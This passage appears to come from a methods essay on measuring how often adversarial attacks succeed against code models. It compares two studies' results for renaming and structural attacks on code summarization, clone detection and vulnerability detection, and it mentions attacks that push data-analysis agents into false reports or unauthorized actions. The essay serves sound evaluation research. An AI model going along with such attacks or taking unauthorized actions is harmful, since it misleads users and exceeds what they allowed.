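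Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss when success rates can be compared for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI system to comply with harmful requests. Their argument applies to code models too. Two success rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each estimate is accurate. Comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another would be invalid, however many patients took part. A significance test wouldn't help, because it accounts only for random variation in the sample.

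### Summaries that score zero before the attack

Suppose a model summarizes 100 functions. Twenty of the summaries score 0 before the attack, and 30 more score 0 after it. The success rate depends on how a study counts the first 20.

| Treatment of the 20 summaries | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | (20 + 30)/100 | 50% |
| Exclude them | 30/80 | 37.5% |
| Keep them in the denominator as failures | 30/100 | 30% |

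If summaries that score 0 before the attack count as successes, an attack that does nothing has a success rate of 20% on the first model. How these summaries are counted can also change which model looks more vulnerable. Suppose a second model produces 100 summaries, of which 40 score 0 before the attack and 25 more do after it. Its success rate is 65% if the 40 count as successes, 41.7% if they are excluded, and 25% if they count as failures. It looks more vulnerable than the first model by the first two calculations and less vulnerable by the last.

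Duan and colleagues exclude summaries that scored 0 before the attack, but Du and colleagues don't explain how they treat such summaries. Du and colleagues skip misclassified inputs and functions without identifiers, and they call the excluded inputs a small proportion. That description fits their classifiers, which were right on 96% to more than 99% of inputs, but it would fit summarization only if few summaries scored 0 before the attack.

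The totals that Du and colleagues report don't show whether they excluded any summaries either. Running five attack methods on three models, with 4,000 inputs for each of three tasks, would make 180,000 attacks, and they say they attacked more than 150,000 programs. The classifiers' errors account for only about 3,000 of the difference. If the reported total covers only the main experiment, they could have excluded anywhere from none to about 45% of the summaries.

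Even so, eligibility alone can't explain the gap in ALERT's results. If Du and colleagues counted summaries that already scored 0 as successes, their rates should be higher than those of Duan and colleagues, but they are lower. If they counted them as failures, such summaries can have made up at most 6.2% of the total for CodeBERT, because MHM succeeded on 93.80% of its functions. That would lower Duan and colleagues' 62.50% to no less than 58.6%, which is still ten points above Du and colleagues' 48.58%. For CodeGPT, the same calculation gives at least 34.8%, compared with 23.50%.

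Eligibility also cannot explain why the ranking of the two attacks reversed. Both attacks target the same model and functions, so the one that produces more new zeros has the higher rate under all three treatments. The order could change only if a team used a different treatment for each attack.

### Other differences between the two studies

The papers document several other differences.

| | Du and colleagues | Duan and colleagues |
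|---|---|---|
| Functions for summarization | 4,000, drawn at random from 10,955 | Test set of 10,955, number attacked not stated |
| CodeBERT's BLEU-4 before the attack | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| CodeGPT's BLEU-4 before the attack | 15.36 | 19.68 |
| Third victim model | PLBART | CodeT5 |
| ALERT's code | Original code with limited changes | Official code |
| ALERT's settings | 30 candidates per identifier, with an iteration limit that depends on the number of identifiers | Recommended defaults, values not listed |
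| BeamAttack's code | Their own | Released code |
| Runs | Number not stated | Average of three |

It is uncertain which of these differences caused the gap, but some are unlikely causes. With 4,000 functions, the margin of sampling error around 48.58% is only about 1.5 points, or 2.2 points if half the functions were ineligible. CodeGPT was clearly not the same model in both studies, since its starting scores differ by more than four points. But CodeBERT's starting scores are identical, and ALERT's success rates on it still differ by 14 points.

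A more likely cause is how each team adapted ALERT, originally an attack on classifiers, to summaries. A renaming attack needs a number that measures whether a new name has helped. For a classifier, this is the probability of the correct label. For a summary, it could be the probability of the reference summary or the BLEU score. Duan and colleagues use the BLEU score in their own attack, Strike, whereas Du and colleagues describe BeamAttack as lowering the probability of the true label. Neither team states what it used for ALERT. A search that tries to lower BLEU directly should reach a BLEU score of 0 more often than one that uses probability.

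Different BLEU software could also produce a gap, if one team smoothed its scores and the other didn't.

Neither explanation works for clone detection, which involves no BLEU score. Both teams used the same split of the same dataset, with 4,000 test pairs, and both papers report a score of 96.52% for CodeGPT on unaltered pairs. Yet ALERT's success rate was almost twice as high in the study by Duan and colleagues. Some difference in the attack's code or settings, or in the model's weights, must have affected the clone detection results, and it may have affected summarization too.

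ALERT may have made larger changes to the code in the later study, and attacks that change more tend to succeed more often. Both teams used CodeBERT's internal representations to measure how similar the altered code was to the original. For ALERT's attacks on CodeGPT in clone detection, the average similarity was 98.62% in the study by Du and colleagues and 96.44% in the later study by Duan and colleagues. For its attacks on CodeBERT's summaries, the averages were 99.07% and 97.47%. The evidence is weak, though, because BeamAttack's similarity on CodeBERT's summaries was also lower in the later study (98.19% compared with 99.51%), so the two teams may have calculated similarity differently.

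Each study has a possible bias that may help explain BeamAttack's lower rank. Du and colleagues chose the order in which BeamAttack attacks different kinds of statement from success rates on the same test functions they used to evaluate it. This gave it an advantage over ALERT on those functions, but it also won on three further datasets. Duan and colleagues didn't give BeamAttack this advantage, but they note that its released version needs specially prepared data and lacks the code that prepares it, so they couldn't run it on their vulnerability dataset. They report no such problem for summarization, but an attack may well do worse when other people run it without all of its code.

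### Are generation models less robust than classifiers?

Du and colleagues found that their attacks succeeded on 52.25% of summaries on average, compared with 24.39% for clone detection and 22.62% for vulnerability detection. They conclude that code models are less robust on generation tasks. That conclusion follows only if a BLEU score of 0 is about as serious a failure as a wrong label. The attacks must also suit all three tasks equally well, similar rules must determine which inputs are eligible, and the datasets must be typical of their tasks.

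The premise about seriousness is the weakest, because a summary that scores 0 may still be correct, whereas a changed label is always wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a precise success criterion can still measure the wrong thing, for example by counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as unsafe.

If fewer than about 47% of the summaries that scored 0 were wrong or useless, the corrected success rate for summarization would be below the 24.39% for clone detection. Counting wrong summaries that scored above 0 would raise it. Du and colleagues didn't measure how many summaries fell into either group, so either task could have the higher true rate.

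They also report that the attacks needed fewer queries on summarization, 366 per function on average compared with 1,079 for clone detection and 1,182 for vulnerability detection, and they attribute this to the summarization models' low robustness. But an attack stops when it meets the success criterion, so an easy criterion produces both a high success rate and a low number of queries. The query counts therefore aren't independent evidence of low robustness.

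The gap between the tasks also depends heavily on the attack. The next table averages each attack's success rate over the three victim models.

| Attack | Summarization | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 90.6% | 45.6% | 37.3% |
| WIR-Random | 64.9% | 33.6% | 17.8% |
| ACCENT | 46.6% | 32.3% | 30.4% |
| ALERT | 42.2% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| StyleTransfer | 17.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

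Summarization has the highest success rate for all four renaming attacks. StyleTransfer, which doesn't change names, succeeded slightly more often on vulnerability detection than on summarization. This is consistent with the idea that much of the difference comes from names. New names can reduce a summary's word overlap with the reference, which isn't used to score a label such as "vulnerable".

Du and colleagues suggest that models for clone detection learn to ignore edits like StyleTransfer's because their training data contains many pairs of functions that differ in these ways. If so, StyleTransfer's 0.5% success rate on clone detection is partly a result of the training data rather than the type of task.

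The choice of dataset can reverse the ranking of tasks by success rate. Duan and colleagues found that Strike succeeded on 98.54% of inputs for vulnerability detection, 73.51% for summarization and 35.50% for clone detection. By Du and colleagues' reasoning, this would suggest that summarization, a generation task, is more robust than vulnerability detection but less robust than clone detection, which are both classification tasks.

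The vulnerability figures differ widely between the studies, although both count changed labels. Du and colleagues found that ALERT succeeded against CodeBERT on 4.23% of inputs from one collection of Java programs and 0.14% from another, called Juliet. Duan and colleagues used the C version of Juliet, and ALERT succeeded on 50.49%. Their CodeBERT labeled only 63.76% of the unaltered C functions correctly. A model with such low accuracy on a two-label task probably has low confidence in many of its correct labels, so a small change to the code can flip them. Excluding the inputs it gets wrong doesn't remove this difference.

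Better evidence could still support the claim. People could judge a random sample of the attacked summaries, and the study could count as successes only those that were accurate before the attack and false after it. This would make the summarization rate more like a rate of changed labels.

Researchers could also measure how often each criterion is met without an attack by training a second copy of each model with a different random seed and running it on the unaltered inputs. Suppose the second copy of the summarizer scores 0 on 40% of the functions for which the first scored above 0, while the second copy of the classifier mislabels only 2% of the inputs that the first got right. Then most of the gap between 52% and 24% could come from the criteria. If the second copies met the two criteria about equally often, the conclusion would be much stronger for these three tasks, but a claim about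 generation in general would need more than one generation task.

### Averages over several tasks

When Duan and colleagues removed parts of the Strike attack, they reported only the average success rate over the three tasks. For the full attack against CodeBERT, that average combines 41.98% for clone detection, 98.88% for vulnerability detection and 89.98% for summarization. The three rates have equal weight, although success means a changed label in the first two tasks and a score of zero in summarization.

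A drop in the average is hard to interpret because it could come from one task or from all three. Removing the structural changes lowered the average by about 14 points. Each task may have lost about 14 points, or clone detection may have lost its entire 42 points while the other two tasks lost nothing. In the second case, structural changes would be essential for clone detection and useless for summarization.

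Duan and colleagues write that attacks which only rename identifiers do particularly badly on summarization, and they take this as a sign that structural changes add a lot. But ALERT, which only renames, reached about two-thirds of Strike's success rate on summarization and only half on clone detection. Structural changes may still help with summarization, but results for each task without those changes would be much better evidence, and the paper gives only the average across tasks.

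Comparisons within each task are more reliable. Duan and colleagues tested Strike against the strongest competing attack for each task and model, and the difference was statistically significant in all nine cases. Each test compares two attacks on the same inputs under the same criterion, so it doesn't matter whether a changed label is as serious as a score of 0. They describe an extra check on the validity of the altered code only for Strike, but this small difference works against Strike, so it can't explain Strike's lead.

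### Scoring the same outputs under several criteria

The clearest way to measure the effect of a criterion is to keep the outputs fixed and change only the scoring. Some results in earlier sections come from such comparisons. The ranking of two victim models under ACCENT depended on whether the summaries were scored with BLEU or METEOR, the ranking of languages for Magicoder-7B depended on the pass rule, and the attacks on PromSec failed when measured with CodeQL but not when measured with unit tests.

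Du et al. and Duan et al. report summarization success rates only under the zero rule. The following example uses invented numbers to show what rescoring could reveal. Two attacks, A and B, each alter the same 100 functions. Every original summary is correct and has a BLEU-4 score of 40.

| Summary after the attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 0, still correct | 40 | 5 |
| Scores 0, false | 15 | 20 |
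| Scores 15, false | 5 | 30 |
| Scores 30, still correct | 10 | 25 |
| Scores 40, unchanged | 30 | 20 |

The same summaries give these results under five different measures:

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | 55% | 25% | A |
| Loss of at least half the score | 60% | 55% | A |
| Fall of at least 10 points | 70% | 80% | B |
| False summary | 20% | 50% | B |
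| Mean fall in score | 24.3 points | 20.0 points | A |

Attack A mostly produces paraphrases, while attack B mostly produces errors. If a paper reported only success rates under the zero rule, A would appear more than twice as strong as B, even though B misleads readers two and a half times as often.

Rescoring has a limit because an attack usually searches for outputs that meet its own criterion. An attack that follows the zero rule may stop at correct paraphrases, so its saved outputs may contain fewer false summaries than an attack aimed at false summaries would find. Chouldechova and colleagues separate selecting a response from judging it in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. They compare the success rate when the final judge also selects the best of several responses with the rate when a different scorer selects it. Attacks on summaries could use the same design, with BLEU to guide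 the search and a person or another model to judge the result.

### What a study needs to publish

*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), which tests attacks on AI systems that analyze databases, is a useful example of how to report results. Some of its attacks are meant to waste resources, and these count as successful if a request uses more than five times the tokens or time of a normal one. Others are meant to make the system report a false figure or take an unauthorized action. The paper explains each cut-off, varies two of them, and gives the full distribution of results for unauthorized actions, so readers can apply a stricter cut-off.

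For attacks on summaries, a table of how many scores fell into each range before and after the attack would do the same for any fixed BLEU cut-off. A relative cut-off needs the two scores for each function, and a criterion based on meaning needs the summaries themselves. To let others apply any of these criteria, a study would have to publish:

- the original function, the altered function and the reference, with the function's number in the benchmark
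- the model's output before and after the attack, including the outputs of failed attacks
- the number of functions drawn, the number skipped for each reason, and the number attacked
- the program that computed the scores, with its version and its smoothing setting
- the victim model's weights and the settings it used to generate text
- the attack's code and settings, including its query limit, its stopping rule and the score that guided its search.

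Failed attacks matter for rescoring but are easy to leave out. In the invented example, 30 of attack B's 50 false summaries score 15, so the zero rule counts them as failures. A file containing only successful attacks would omit them.

The list for code generation is similar, except that the tests and their results replace the reference and the BLEU score. The method for producing altered prompts needs the same care. Paul and colleagues note that generating paraphrases in a different way tests a different situation.

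Publishing every summary produced during an attack would be better still, because others could then look for false ones that the search passed over. This would take little storage. The five attacks by Du and colleagues made at most about 22 million queries to the summarization models. At 60 characters per summary, the outputs would be about 1.3 gigabytes before compression. For renaming attacks, the altered functions could be stored as short lists of old and new names.
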